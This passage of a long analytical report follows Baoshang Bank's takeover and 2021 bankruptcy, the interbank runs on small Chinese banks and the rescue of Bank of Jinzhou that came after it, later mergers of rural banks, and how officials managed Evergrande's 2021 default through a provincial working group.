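More than 400 corporate creditors with claims above 50 million yuan also received full protection, so 99.98 percent of corporate creditors lost nothing. Baoshang had about 63,600 corporate and institutional customers, so perhaps a dozen companies lost money. Nearly all the losses therefore fell on banks and other financial institutions.

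Large creditors lost more than 30 billion yuan, Caixin's sources said. That is consistent with the official average loss of 10 percent, applied to roughly 300 billion yuan of interbank claims. One of the largest losers was Huishang Bank in Anhui province. In August 2019 its executives said that they had a payment guarantee from regulators and that Baoshang had affected the bank only slightly, but people close to Huishang told Caixin (2019) that it had lost about 6 billion yuan.

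Some experts thought the terms were too generous. The takeover official replied that the 500,000 yuan limit applied only when a bank went straight into bankruptcy. He also argued that paying everyone in full would have encouraged institutions to keep buying illegal high-interest products without checking the risk, according to Caixin's *Regulators Move to Restructure Troubled Baoshang Bank* (2019). Even the mild haircut that regulators chose made lenders wary of other small banks.

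### How the state imposed losses without a law for it

The takeover order alone could not reduce Baoshang's debts, so the regulators combined creditors' agreement, a contract clause and a bankruptcy court.

The company that manages the deposit insurance fund offered to buy the protected part of each large claim, and creditors signed contracts to sell. It had finished this process by 7 June, two weeks after the takeover. Creditors could in theory refuse, but the PBOC later estimated that without public money they would have recovered less than 60 percent on average. Those who signed kept the rest of their claims against Baoshang.

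In December 2015 Baoshang issued 6.5 billion yuan of ten-year tier-two bonds, a kind of subordinated debt that regulators count towards a bank's capital because its holders take losses before ordinary creditors. The prospectus allowed the bank to cancel the bonds without asking the holders if a "trigger event" occurred. On 11 November 2020 the two regulators confirmed that Baoshang was insolvent and could not survive. Two days later the bank wrote off the entire principal and 585.6 million yuan of unpaid interest, as Caixin's *Insolvent Baoshang Bank Won’t Pay Up on $1 Billion Bond* (2020) reports.

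The bank had already missed an interest payment in December 2019, according to GlobalCapital's *China’s bank capital market comes of age*. The full write-down still surprised the market. Investors had expected to recover something, according to a source cited in Yicai Global's *China’s Tinier Banks Face Bond Hurdle After Baoshang Writes Off USD992 Million*. The prospectus gave little basis for that hope, which suggests that investors still believed in a rescue 18 months into the takeover.

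The court came last, after the officials had moved the usable business elsewhere.

### Two buyers and 170 billion yuan of public money

The takeover team had hoped to sell Baoshang to new investors. It started the restructuring in September 2019, but nobody wanted to put capital into a bank with such large losses. The team then split the business in two.

A new lender, Mengshang Bank, opened on 30 April 2020 and took over Baoshang's wealth-management business and its operations in Inner Mongolia. Mengshang is not allowed to expand outside the region. The deposit insurance fund paid 6.6 billion yuan for 27.5 percent of the new bank, which implies total capital of about 24 billion yuan. The regional government, local state-owned companies, Huishang and a subsidiary of China Construction Bank own the rest.

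Huishang also bought the four branches outside Inner Mongolia, in Beijing, Shenzhen, Chengdu and Ningbo. It was an unusual buyer because it had just lost so much at Baoshang. The deposit insurance fund gave it 34.4 billion yuan to help cover the losses on what it bought. As at Anbang, a rescue fund became part owner of the business it had saved. The deposit insurance fund invested 8.89 billion yuan in Huishang's shares and became its largest shareholder, with 11.22 percent, according to Wang.

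Wang doubts that Baoshang needed a successor, since regulators could have paid the depositors or transferred them to another bank and let Baoshang close. In her account, Inner Mongolia's government wanted to keep a bank that employed local people and lent to its projects. The PBOC instead emphasises the danger to the interbank market. That danger is a good reason to pay Baoshang's lenders, but it does not explain why the region needed a new bank. The lack of a willing buyer may be part of the reason, because somebody had to serve 4.67 million individual customers.

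The authorities used about 170 billion yuan of public funds. Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China's First Bank Failure in Decades* (2020) lists 80 billion in central bank loans (relending) and another 23.5 billion in short-term central bank loans to keep Baoshang supplied with cash. The remaining 66 billion or so presumably came from the deposit insurance fund, which would be consistent with Baoshang having used more than half of the fund's balance. Some of the fund's money went to Huishang and Mengshang, and some bought Tomorrow's bad loans, which had a face value of 150 billion yuan, at market prices that must have been very low.

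The 170 billion therefore measures support and is probably larger than the final loss, since borrowers may repay the central bank loans and the fund owns shares it could sell. The public still bore most of the cost. If the bondholders' losses are in addition to the 30 billion that other large creditors lost, private lenders bore about 37 billion yuan, or a sixth of the 220 billion shortfall the takeover team found. Baoshang's shareholders lost everything, but by then their 31.8 billion yuan of equity existed only on paper.

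### The bankruptcy, and two figures for the hole

The regulators extended the takeover by six months, to November 2020. On 23 November, with the CBIRC's permission, the Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court accepted a bankruptcy petition that the takeover team had filed in the bank's name. On 7 February 2021, the court declared Baoshang bankrupt. This was the first time a Chinese court had liquidated a commercial bank.

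Baoshang no longer had any business or employees, and it had almost nothing left to distribute to creditors. At the end of October 2020 it had assets of 447 million yuan and net liabilities of about 206 billion, according to *Beijing Court Finalizes Baoshang Bank Liquidation* (Han, 2021). Its assets covered about 0.2 yuan of every 100 yuan of debt. If all creditors ranked equally, the bank in the example above could expect about 20,000 yuan for the 10 million that the state had not covered. No creditor asked the court to restructure Baoshang instead, and the court closed the case in August 2021.

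Other accounts give the shortfall as 220 billion yuan, a figure from the takeover team's audit that covers the whole bank as of 24 May 2019. Baoshang claimed assets of 553.6 billion yuan and liabilities of 521.8 billion on that date. A shortfall of 220 billion means that its assets were worth only about 300 billion, enough to pay 58 percent of what it owed. The PBOC's estimate of less than 60 percent probably comes from this calculation.

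The 206 billion figure is for the shell 17 months later, after the good assets and matching debts had gone to Mengshang and Huishang. Moving assets and debts of equal value out of an insolvent bank shrinks the bank but doesn't change its shortfall, so the two figures should be close. The 14 billion difference probably reflects new valuations and the terms of the transfers. Adding the two figures would count the same loss twice. Much of the 206 billion was presumably owed to the deposit insurance company, which had bought the claims of Baoshang's creditors and could now collect almost nothing on them.

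### Punishment and the end of Tomorrow

The takeover team handed over evidence about more than 100 people. Investigators opened a case against Li in November 2019 and investigated at least six financial regulators in Inner Mongolia. In September 2021, the Party's anti-corruption agency announced that Li Guorong, who helped to supervise the takeover, had misused that power, according to Caixin's *Company Index*. Prosecutors accused Fu Fei of similar misconduct at Anbang.

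Tomorrow lasted a year longer than Baoshang. After Xiao's detention, the authorities had told the group to sell assets and repay what it had taken. It sold two brokerages and its stakes in two regional banks, some of them to state-owned companies. But new debts kept appearing, and regulators suspected that Tomorrow was moving assets between its subsidiaries to gain time. Caixin's sources said the group may have taken more than 500 billion yuan in total from Chinese financial institutions.

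In July 2020 the regulators seized nine more Tomorrow firms at once: four insurers, two brokerages, two trust companies and a futures company, according to Caixin's *China Allows Baoshang Bank to Go Bankrupt in Final Cleanup* (2020). One official explained the businesses were too closely connected to take over separately. If regulators had seized them one by one, Tomorrow could have moved money out of the firms not yet seized. Officials also thought the market could withstand the takeovers, since they had spent a year restoring order after Baoshang.

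In August 2022 a Shanghai court sentenced Xiao to 13 years in prison and fined Tomorrow 55.03 billion yuan, about a third of what the group had borrowed from Baoshang alone.

Mengshang made a profit in 2024 for the fourth year in a row, according to *The Next Step for Deposit Insurance* (Ding and Zhang, 2025). It earned 180 million yuan, 65.2 percent more than the year before. Its bad-loan ratio fell to 1.02 percent, and its reserves were almost three times its bad loans. But the profit was less than 1 percent of the capital the bank seems to have started with, and it excludes expected losses from 12 village banks, small rural lenders that Mengshang had absorbed.

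## Bank of Jinzhou and the loss of confidence in small banks after Baoshang

The losses at Baoshang were modest, but lenders in China's interbank market had not suffered any for two decades. Within days of the takeover, they stopped buying the debt of many other small banks. Two weeks later, Bank of Jinzhou, in the northeastern province of Liaoning, could hardly borrow. The PBOC arranged a guarantee for its new debt, and state-owned investors then bought into the bank. Its creditors lost nothing, and neither did those of five other banks that the authorities rescued after Baoshang.

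### Why small banks depended on NCDs

The big state-owned banks collect deposits from all over the country, which a city or rural bank cannot do. Chinese banks began issuing negotiable certificates of deposit (NCDs) in 2013, and small banks used them to make up for the deposits they lacked. In 2018 some small banks got as much as 40 percent of their funding from NCDs, according to Caixin's *Shanghai Bank’s Plea for Help Highlights Funding Stress in Key Debt Market* (2020). Large banks bought most of these NCDs. The whole NCD market totaled 10.2 trillion yuan at the end of May 2019, according to NAFMII (2019), an industry association.

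NCDs mature in one month to one year, while the average commercial loan in China lasts about three years. A bank that funds loans with NCDs therefore has to keep selling new ones to repay the old. For each issue, it announces an amount, a maturity and a yield. If far too few investors subscribe, the issue fails and the bank raises nothing.

Buyers relied on the implicit guarantee. A trader at a commercial bank admitted in MNI's *PBOC To Boost Liquidity After Bank Takeover* that "we did not really consider the counterparty credit risk in interbank transactions."

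A haircut of about 10 percent was enough to undermine lenders' confidence in small banks. A lender who thought a small bank had a 5 percent chance of failing within a year would expect to lose nothing if the state always paid in full, but 0.5 percent of the loan if it paid 90 percent. Small and medium-sized banks that managed to sell NCDs in the spring and early summer of 2019 paid on average only 0.23 percentage points more than the benchmark interbank rate, so the expected loss would have exceeded the extra interest. Lenders also could not be sure that the next haircut would be as small.

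The calculation applied to all the banks that the state might let fail, and there were many. In April 2019 the National Audit Office had reported that numerous small banks in seven provincial-level regions had high bad-loan ratios, little capital and hidden bad assets, according to Caixin's *Baoshang Bank Takeover Exposes Funding Conundrum of Small Banks* (2019). Three weeks after the takeover, many lenders were drawing up "white lists" of small banks that they would still lend to, GlobalCapital's *China banking* reports. Unlike a blacklist, a white list cut off banks that nobody had examined as well as those with a bad reputation.

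### The rescue of Bank of Jinzhou

Jinzhou looked a lot like Baoshang. It was slightly larger, and its balance sheet had grown by nearly 50 percent in 2016 and over 30 percent in 2017, according to BOFIT (2019), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. It had also failed to publish its 2018 accounts, and trading in its Hong Kong shares had stopped on 1 April. At the end of May its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned, citing signs that some borrowers had not used their loans for the stated purposes.

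In the 15 days before the Baoshang announcement, Jinzhou sold 18 issues of negotiable certificates of deposit and raised 5.8 billion yuan. In the 15 days or so after it, the bank sold two issues and raised 0.2 billion. *Let a Small Bank Fail* (Liu, Wang and Zhou, 2024) attributes the drop to Baoshang. Some lenders would surely have left anyway once the auditor resigned, but they had kept lending in early May despite the missing accounts.

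On 10 June Jinzhou announced that it would issue 2 billion yuan of guaranteed six-month NCDs. A state-owned credit insurer backed by the PBOC would cover any shortfall in repayment. The PBOC had created this type of guarantee in 2018 for private companies' bonds and had never used it for NCDs. According to Caixin's *PBOC Backs Troubled Jinzhou Bank's $289 Million of CDs* (2019), the yield was 3.21 percent, in line with the market average. Jinzhou could borrow at that rate without an auditor because buyers were now relying on the state's credit.

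The authorities withdrew the guarantee on 30 July, two days after Jinzhou announced its new investors. These were a subsidiary of the state-owned Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the country's largest bank, and two state-owned companies that specialise in bad debt. Sources told Caixin (2019) that the three would end up with about 25 percent of Jinzhou. A manager from ICBC became its president. The investors bought their shares from existing shareholders "under the support and guidance" of officials, so the money presumably went to the sellers rather than to Jinzhou.

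Bank of Jinzhou badly needed capital. In August it finally published its 2018 accounts, which showed a loss of 4.5 billion yuan after a profit of 9.1 billion the year before. Its bad-loan ratio, supposedly 1.04 percent, was 4.99 percent at the end of 2018 and 6.88 percent by the middle of 2019. Its capital had fallen to 7.47 percent of its risk-weighted assets, below the required 10.5 percent.

A second round, announced in March 2020, brought in new capital. Caixin's *PBOC to Become Bank of Jinzhou Biggest Shareholder in Latest Bailout* (2020) describes a plan for two state bodies to buy new shares for nearly 12.1 billion yuan. Liaoning's provincial finance company would take 6.65 percent of the enlarged bank. Chengfang Huida, a company controlled by the PBOC, would take 37.69 percent for up to 10.3 billion yuan. Chengfang Huida had net assets of about 500,000 yuan and planned to borrow the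 money from its shareholders.

Jinzhou would also sell assets valued at 150 billion yuan to Chengfang Huida and buy a 15-year debt instrument worth 75 billion yuan from the provincial company and the manager of the deposit insurance fund. In effect, it would swap doubtful assets for a long-term claim on the state. The old shareholders' percentage stakes in the bank shrank by 44 percent, but they kept their shares, whereas Baoshang's shareholders lost everything.

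The authorities may have been gentler with Jinzhou because no single owner had looted it, but timing probably mattered more. The PBOC had been telling the market that Baoshang was an isolated case caused by Tomorrow's embezzlement, and a second haircut within weeks would have shown lenders otherwise.

Hengfeng Bank, a medium-sized bank in Shandong province, also needed the central government's help. In August 2019 it received approval for a restructuring with investment from the province and a unit of China's sovereign wealth fund. Local governments rescued the other four, Bank of Jilin, Harbin Bank, Bank of Gansu and Chengdu Rural Commercial Bank, by buying existing or new shares. Anbang's takeover team had been trying to sell Chengdu Rural since 2018. Chengdu Rural's difficulties, like Jinzhou's, began before the Baoshang takeover. The takeover probably had more effect on when these banks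 lost their lenders than on whether they were sound.

### Which banks suffered runs

Magnani and Wang (2023), in *Wholesale Funding Runs, Spreads and Central Bank Interventions*, studied 187 banks that regularly sold NCDs, excluding the four largest state-owned banks. Their data cover the 13 weeks from 22 April to 19 July 2019 and include failed issues, which show how much each bank tried to borrow. They counted a bank as suffering a run in any week when at least 90 percent of the amount it offered went unsold.

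Before the Baoshang takeover, less than 2 percent of the banks were suffering a run in a given week. In the three weeks after it, the share rose to as much as 25 percent. A bank suffering a run replaced on average a tenth of the NCDs that came due, while the others sold more than twice what they needed. On 14 June the PBOC announced support for small and medium-sized banks, and over the next five weeks the share of banks suffering a run fell to around 6 percent.

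In the runs, lenders avoided banks that were smaller or less profitable or had more bad loans. Each extra percentage point on a bank's bad-loan ratio raised its risk of a run by about ten percentage points more after the takeover than before.

After the takeover, banks that lenders distrusted could not solve the problem by offering to pay more, as borrowers normally can. Magnani and Wang compared each bank's offers over time and found that those with higher yields were more likely to fail. They suspect that lenders would not lend above a certain yield. An unusually high offer may also have looked like desperation. The comparison cannot fully exclude a simpler explanation, that banks raised their yields in the weeks when lenders had already heard bad news about them.

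Magnani and Wang then used a model to estimate whether the banks' finances justified the runs. In the model, lenders see the true value of a bank's assets and refuse to renew their loans if the ratio of that value to the bank's debts falls below a threshold. Each lender fears that the others will leave first and force the bank to sell assets at a loss, so lenders may run even on a solvent bank. As long as they believe in a full guarantee, the threshold is zero and they always renew.

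In Magnani and Wang's model, fitted to the 2019 data, a bank suffered a run after the takeover if its ratio of assets to debt was below about 1.036. A bank with assets worth 102 yuan for every 100 yuan of debt was therefore solvent but would have suffered a run. The PBOC's support lowered the threshold to almost 1, so the same bank could borrow again. An estimated 63 percent of the runs in the immediate aftermath hit solvent banks. The model closely matches the observed frequency of runs, but the true value of a bank's assets can't be observed, and Magnani and Wang had to infer it from the same market data. The 63 percent figure is therefore much less certain than the count of runs.

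### A shortage of confidence, not of cash

To find out why lenders left, Liu and colleagues compared NCDs from banks that the PBOC classes as systemically important with those from all other banks, between October 2018 and December 2019. If lenders still expected the state to save the important banks, only the others should have suffered. This method, difference-in-differences, removes effects common to both groups, such as a general rise in interest rates. The PBOC's first official list dates from 2021, so the researchers presumably applied a later classification to 2019, when lenders still had to guess which banks would be on the list.

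After 24 May, the less important banks had to pay higher yields and sold a smaller share of what they offered, while the important banks saw little change. The gap in yields between the two groups persisted.

Liu and colleagues tested whether lenders had simply realised that banks like Baoshang were riskier than they had thought. The results barely changed when they excluded the banks that most resembled it, namely privately controlled banks and city banks of a similar size. They also tested for a general shortage of cash and for losses at banks that had lent to Baoshang, and concluded that neither explained the gap. The effect was stronger in provinces with weaker public finances, where a local rescue was less credible, which fits their explanation that lenders had lost confidence in future bailouts.

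Their paper and Magnani and Wang's seem to disagree about what the PBOC did in the meantime. Liu and colleagues refer to large-scale cash injections, while Magnani and Wang find nothing unusual before 14 June. The daily figures largely settle the matter. Zhou and Galbraith (2019), in *After Baoshang rescue, China central bank pours cash into banking system*, report that the PBOC injected a net 250 billion yuan on 29 May, its largest daily amount in more than four months. The week's total was 430 billion. But the last injection on that scale had come in January, before the Lunar New Year, when the PBOC routinely supplies extra cash. Magnani and Wang compare the late May injection with such seasonal ones and find it similar.

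The PBOC also took much of the money back the following week, when it withdrew a net 283 billion yuan, according to Duan (2019) in *PBOC Steps Up Liquidity Support for More Small, Medium Banks*. It lent banks 500 billion yuan on 6 June, but 463 billion of older loans fell due the same day. Over the two weeks, the net injection was about 147 billion yuan. Magnani and Wang are not quite right to date all targeted support from 14 June, because the extra 37 billion yuan lent on 6 June was for small and medium-sized banks, and the guarantee for Jinzhou came on 10 June.

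General injections of cash could do little for a bank that other banks distrusted. According to *Beijing’s Credibility and the Baoshang Bank Dilemma*, a note by the research firm Rhodium Group, the PBOC deals directly only with larger banks, which are supposed to lend the money on. On 29 May the main short-term lending rate fell from 3.54 to 2.81 percent, so the market as a whole had cash. But small banks were still failing to sell their NCDs, which supports Liu and colleagues' explanation.

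The June measures addressed the problem more directly. The PBOC expanded two lending programmes for small and medium-sized banks by a combined 300 billion yuan and let them use NCDs as collateral. It also paid for more guarantees like Jinzhou's. Officials called in six big state-owned banks and nine large brokerages and fund managers and asked them to support weaker institutions. Market sources told Rhodium Group that some of these requests were orders to lend. Pressure on the larger institutions may therefore explain part of the recovery that Magnani and Wang attribute to the PBOC's support.

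The recovery was also less complete than Magnani and Wang's 6 percent figure suggests. In July, banks rated below the top grade were still selling only 20 to 50 percent of the NCDs they offered, compared with 65 to 75 percent before the takeover. A bank that sells 30 percent of its offer is short of money, but it is not suffering a run by their definition.

### What China gained from the haircut

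The main benefit was that interest rates began to depend more on the borrower. Liu and colleagues find that a bank's profits and bad loans had no detectable effect on the yield it paid before the takeover, but did afterwards, though only for the less important banks. Magnani and Wang find that lenders had already paid some attention to risk. In their data, a rating below the top grade added about 0.06 percentage points to a bank's yield before the takeover and 0.36 after the PBOC's support arrived.

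Li and Yi (2025), in *Financial safety net and market discipline*, find that the Baoshang losses had a more lasting effect on how lenders treated regional banks than ordinary market shocks did. But they find that deposit insurance had an even broader effect. It had made clear to lenders which claims it covered, without imposing losses on anyone.

Researchers disagree about whether small banks became more careful. Liu and colleagues conclude that small banks took fewer risks once lenders were watching them. Xu, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Spillover Effect of Bank Distress*, find that the loans of Baoshang's peers became substantially riskier. Both could be true if banks made safer new loans while their existing borrowers, now short of credit, got into trouble. Banks with higher funding costs may also have chased higher returns.

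This benefit came with harm to sound banks too. In January 2020 Shanghai Huarui Bank, a private lender to small companies, publicly asked the PBOC to give strong support to private banks' NCDs. It withdrew the statement within two days and published a version without the request. That month Caixin examined the plans of 29 mostly small and midsize banks, many of which expected to have fewer NCDs outstanding in 2020 than in 2019. Regulators wanted small banks to depend less on the interbank market, but hardly through runs, many of which were probably on solvent banks.

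### Back to full rescues

The state has mostly gone back to paying creditors in full, and creditors lost nothing in the six rescues that followed Baoshang. The next large bankruptcy was Liaoyang Rural Commercial Bank's, also in Liaoning, in 2022. Shenyang Rural Commercial Bank finished taking over its business on 2 July, according to Zou (2022). The regulator approved the Liaoyang bank's bankruptcy a month later.

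As at Baoshang, a successor took over the business before a court took the shell. But the deposit insurance fund spent 36.86 billion yuan on Liaoyang and a village bank Liaoyang had founded, according to PBOC's *Income and Expenses of Deposit Insurance Fund in 2022*. That was three quarters of the premiums the fund collected that year. Such a large sum for a rural bank suggests that the fund covered most of what creditors would otherwise have lost.

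Depositors at the village banks in Henan and Anhui, where the fund did not pay, had a harder time in 2022 and protested for almost three months. Regulators had advanced 18.04 billion yuan in four rounds by 12 August, according to Global Times' *Financial regulators pay $2.68 billion to defuse rural bank scandal* (2022). Later that month, many small depositors who should already have received their money were still waiting, BOFIT (2022) reported.

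Since then the authorities have mostly merged weak banks into stronger ones before they fail. Bruegel's *China’s dual banking system*, written after the Jinzhou rescue, had predicted this. The number of small rural banks fell from 3,603 to 2,933 in 2025, according to 杜 (2026), in *一年减少670家！农村中小银行加速减量提质*. By 10 September 2026 another 401 small banks had announced mergers or dissolutions, according to 金融界's *401家中小银行合并解散* (2026). The acquiring bank usually takes on all the debts and deposits and turns the old offices into its own branches. ICBC likewise received approval in October 2025 to take over Bank of Jinzhou's assets, debts, branches and staff, according to Caixin's *China’s Biggest Bank ICBC to Absorb Troubled Lender in State Rescue* (2025).

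The deposit insurance fund's spending on troubled banks has meanwhile fallen, from 103.1 billion yuan in 2020 and 91.1 billion in 2022 to 13.6 billion in 2025, according to Caixin's *China's Bank Bailout Fund Spending Hits Six-Year Low* (2026). Yet 670 rural banks disappeared in 2025. Some were healthy, but a merger also lets the acquiring bank absorb losses that the fund might otherwise have had to cover. Critics cited by Caixin (2025) warn that such rescues burden healthy institutions without solving the underlying problems. ICBC can easily support Jinzhou, whose last published assets were less than 2 percent of ICBC's.

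A merger of many weak rural banks has no such partner. *Less is more* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) compares Hainan Rural Commercial Bank in 2025 with the banks that formed it, as they were in 2022. The bad-loan ratio fell from an average of 4.16 percent to 2.79 percent, and capital rose from 12.39 to 13.86 percent. But the return on assets fell from 0.61 to 0.44 percent, which leaves the new bank with less profit, relative to its assets, to cover future bad loans.

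Lenders to small banks therefore have good reason to expect full repayment again, though they can be less certain of it than before 2019. The pending Financial Law would make it easier to write down their claims.

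## Evergrande: a managed collapse without a formal takeover

China Evergrande Group, once the country's largest property developer, defaulted in December 2021 with about $300 billion of liabilities. The authorities never seized it as they had Anbang and Baoshang, because the takeover power covers only financial firms. Instead, Guangdong province sent a working group, a team of officials that steers a troubled company without a takeover order. Evergrande kept its board, its shareholders and, until 2023, its founder. Officials focused on finishing homes and left most other creditors to wait. By late 2026, courts in Hong Kong and Guangzhou were liquidating the group's two main companies, and another court had sentenced the founder to life in prison. Creditors outside the mainland were still waiting for a first payment from the Hong Kong liquidators.

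### Who financed Evergrande

Hui Ka Yan (Xu Jiayin in Mandarin) founded Evergrande in 1996. Like most Chinese developers, it sold flats before it built them. The buyer pays a deposit, usually borrows the rest from a bank, and starts repaying the mortgage during construction. The developer receives the cash long before it hands over the flat and can spend it on land for the next project. Like Anbang's short-term policies, this method works only while sales keep growing.

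Evergrande's liabilities rose from 362 billion yuan in 2014 to 1,520 billion in 2017, according to *Evergrande and China’s Real Estate Sector* (Ong, Pande and colleagues, 2021), a note from AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. By June 2021 the company had 798 projects in 234 cities, and its assets equaled 2.3 percent of China's GDP. It had also expanded into bottled water, football and electric cars. When banks were reluctant to lend, it borrowed from its suppliers and sold investment products to the public.

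China Evergrande Group's *Annual Report 2021* shows whom it owed at the end of that year:

| Creditors | Billion yuan |
| --- | --- |
| Buyers who had paid for homes they had not received | 974 |
| Banks, bondholders and other lenders | 607 |
| Builders and suppliers of materials | 585 |
| Others with unpaid bills | 308 |
| Other liabilities | 105 |

Lenders accounted for less than a quarter of Evergrande's liabilities, and home buyers for well over a third. Most of its creditors were households and companies in the building trade, whereas nearly all of Baoshang's large creditors had been financial institutions, which could assess a borrower's credit. About 25 percent of Evergrande's borrowings were in US or Hong Kong dollars. These came to some 154 billion yuan, or 6 percent of all liabilities.

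These figures come from accounts that the company published in July 2023, more than a year late. They look much worse than the earlier ones. In June 2021 the company had reported liabilities of 1,967 billion yuan. Six months later the total was 2,580 billion, although the company's borrowings had hardly grown.

False accounting probably explains much of the difference. A developer should book a sale as revenue only when the buyer gets the flat, and until then the buyer's money counts as a debt. In 2024 regulators accused Evergrande's main company in mainland China of booking more than 560 billion yuan of sales too early, according to The Straits Times' *China Evergrande founder sentenced to life in prison for ‘heinous crime’* (2026). Each early booking removed a debt to a buyer from the accounts and created a profit. The company paid large dividends while reporting such profits, and Hui received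 more than $7 billion in dividends over about a decade.

### The three red lines

In August 2020 regulators introduced what became known as the "three red lines", a set of borrowing limits for selected developers. A developer that crossed any of them faced restrictions on how much more it could borrow. Around the same time, regulators stopped trust products from investing in property development and capped property loans as a share of banks' lending. The table compares Evergrande's reported figures with the limits as Ong and colleagues describe them.

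| Test | Limit | June 2020 | June 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liabilities to assets | 70% or less | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Net debt to equity | 100% or less | 219% | 117.6% |
| Cash to short-term debt | 100% or more | 35.6% | 36.1% |

The official version of the first test excludes money received from presales, so Evergrande's ratio would have been lower than the table shows. The company failed the other two tests by a wide margin, even on accounts that overstated its profits.

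The company responded by repaying lenders, and its interest-bearing debt fell from 835 billion yuan to 572 billion in the year to June 2021. But its total liabilities fell by only 16 billion, so new obligations to suppliers, home buyers and others had replaced nearly all of the debt it repaid. The red lines, which were meant to make developers safer, mostly moved Evergrande's risk from banks to people who knew less about the company and had less protection.

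Officials had an early warning in the second half of 2020, when Evergrande ran so short of cash that it survived only because a group of investors gave up their right to demand $13 billion from it. It then tried to raise money by discounting flats and selling stakes in its businesses.

In 2021 buyers began to avoid Evergrande. Housing sales across China were 16.6 percent higher in the first nine months than a year earlier, but Evergrande's sales in August were down 26 percent. People who pay for unbuilt flats are in effect lending to the developer, and they were pulling back much as banks had stopped buying the debt of small banks after the Baoshang takeover. Evergrande therefore also lost money it needed to finish the flats it had already sold.

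### The default and the working group

Evergrande missed payments on some of its commercial bills, which are IOUs it gave suppliers, in June 2021. In August, construction stopped at sites across the mainland, according to MinterEllison's *Evergrande Ordered to be Wound-Up by Court of First Instance*. The PBOC summoned the company's executives that month and told them to resolve the debts, but it did not take control of the company. On 23 September, Evergrande missed an $83 million interest payment on a dollar bond, but it paid within the 30-day grace period.

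On 3 December China Evergrande Group (2021) told the Hong Kong stock exchange that a creditor had demanded payment under a guarantee of about $260 million. If it failed to pay, other creditors might demand early repayment. That evening the Guangdong government summoned Hui and announced that it would send a working group. The team went "at the request of the company", according to *Sending work group to Evergrande is special case*, an article on the Guangdong news site Newsgd. That wording gave officials a basis for entering a private company that they had no legal power to take over, though Hui probably could not have refused.

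The same article describes the working group as an exception in an otherwise steady industry. The title of Caixin's *China Dusts Off Proven Playbook After Evergrande Default Warning* (2021) suggests that the method was familiar. Both descriptions are fair, because officials often send such teams to troubled companies, but few of those companies can have been as large as Evergrande.

Three days later, Evergrande set up a seven-member risk management committee chaired by Hui. The company's chief financial officer was also a member. The co-chairman came from the province-owned Guangdong Holdings. Three other members came from Cinda (a state-owned company that buys bad debts), the state-owned Yuexiu Group and the state-controlled Guosen Securities. The seventh was a partner at the law firm Zhong Lun, which the committee later proposed to hire as its legal adviser, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported.

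Officials soon controlled Evergrande in practice. According to Caixin's *State-Dispatched Risk Managers Arrive at Evergrande* (2021), they told the managers to report directly to the working group. Siu Shawn, who headed the electric car business, ran daily operations.

The arrangement resembled a takeover but lacked its legal effects. Hui was still Evergrande's chairman when he signed its annual report on 17 July 2023. The police took him away later that year and held him under "residential surveillance", a form of confinement short of formal arrest. The working group also had no deposit insurance fund to buy out creditors, so lawsuits accumulated. At the end of 2021 Evergrande faced 400 pending cases worth at least 30 million yuan each, totalling 116 billion yuan.

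### Homes first

Before the working group arrived, officials made clear that their priority was to restart Evergrande's projects. In October 2021 Zou Lan, who headed financial markets at the PBOC, promised that regulators would ensure the projects got the financial support to resume, according to Caixin's *China's central bank says Evergrande risks are controllable* (2021).

Evergrande's structure allowed its projects to be protected separately. Global Times' *Evergrande spillover risks 'controllable'* (2021) reports Zou's statement that the company had more than 1,000 project subsidiaries, each an independent legal entity. A city could therefore supervise a local project's bank account and release money only for construction there. Without such control, headquarters could have used cash from a sound project to pay a bondholder or rescue a failing project elsewhere.

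At the end of 2021, Evergrande held 31.3 billion yuan, more than half of its cash, in centrally supervised accounts. Part of the 28.8 billion in its other accounts was also restricted. Other provinces and large cities formed their own "risk mitigation teams", according to the Daily Herald. In 2022, after buyers of unfinished flats in many cities stopped paying their mortgages in protest, the central government added special loans through state policy banks to finish stalled homes.

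Evergrande reported handing over homes in 770 projects in 2021. Projects vary in size, so this number doesn't show how many families received a flat, and the money owed to buyers is a better guide. That amount fell by about a quarter, from 974 billion yuan at the end of 2021 to 721 billion a year later, according to China Evergrande Group (2023). All other liabilities rose by 111 billion to 1,716 billion during the same year. This difference is strong evidence that home buyers took priority over other creditors.

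In 2021 Evergrande sold property at an average of about 7,170 yuan per square metre, so a flat of 100 square metres cost about 717,000 yuan. At that price, the company owed buyers the equivalent of 1.4 million flats at the end of 2021 and about 1 million a year later. These estimates are rough, and the real numbers could be quite different because many buyers had signed earlier, before the deepest discounts. Deliveries can't account for the whole change, because cancelled contracts and the loss of entire projects also reduce the amount owed to buyers, while new sales increase it.

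Evergrande's other debts could have grown even if it had stopped spending freely. Its borrowings carried an average interest rate of 8.38 percent, so a year of unpaid interest alone would have added about 51 billion yuan.

### Offshore bondholders last

Foreign and other offshore investors held nearly $20 billion of Evergrande's international bonds, according to Arab News' *Troubled Chinese developer Evergrande says will ‘actively engage’ with creditors* (2021). On the day of the guarantee demand, the PBOC blamed the company's own mismanagement. In a statement translated by China Banking News, it said the offshore dollar market had experienced investors and clear legal procedures for such cases. Bondholders could take this to mean that the state would not pay them and that they should go to court.

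Even without this policy, offshore creditors would have been among the last to be repaid. They had lent to companies outside the mainland, above all to the parent company in the Cayman Islands, while over 90 percent of the group's assets were on the mainland. The parent was connected to the project companies, which held the land and buildings, only through a chain of subsidiaries.

Suppose a project company could sell everything it owned for 100 million yuan. If it owed builders 60 million and a bank 30 million, and needed 20 million to finish flats that buyers had already paid for, it would be 10 million short. The parent, as its shareholder, would receive nothing to pass on to its own bondholders, who could recover money from a project only if it had a surplus after paying its creditors. Officials put local cash under supervision, which prevented anyone from moving it to the parent before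 those creditors were paid.

In January 2022 a group of offshore bondholders complained that Evergrande had not engaged with them properly and asked to be consulted before it sold more assets. Yi Gang, the governor of the PBOC, had said that the authorities would respect creditors' rights in the legal order of payment (BOFIT, 2021), but that order was part of the problem for these bondholders.

Until July 2022, Evergrande's mainland bond investors had mostly received extensions rather than repayment. That month, investors who had already postponed the repayment of one bond rejected a second extension. The result, Caixin reported, was Evergrande's first default on a mainland bond, seven months after rating agencies had declared it in default on its dollar bonds.

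### Removing the financial businesses and selling the rest

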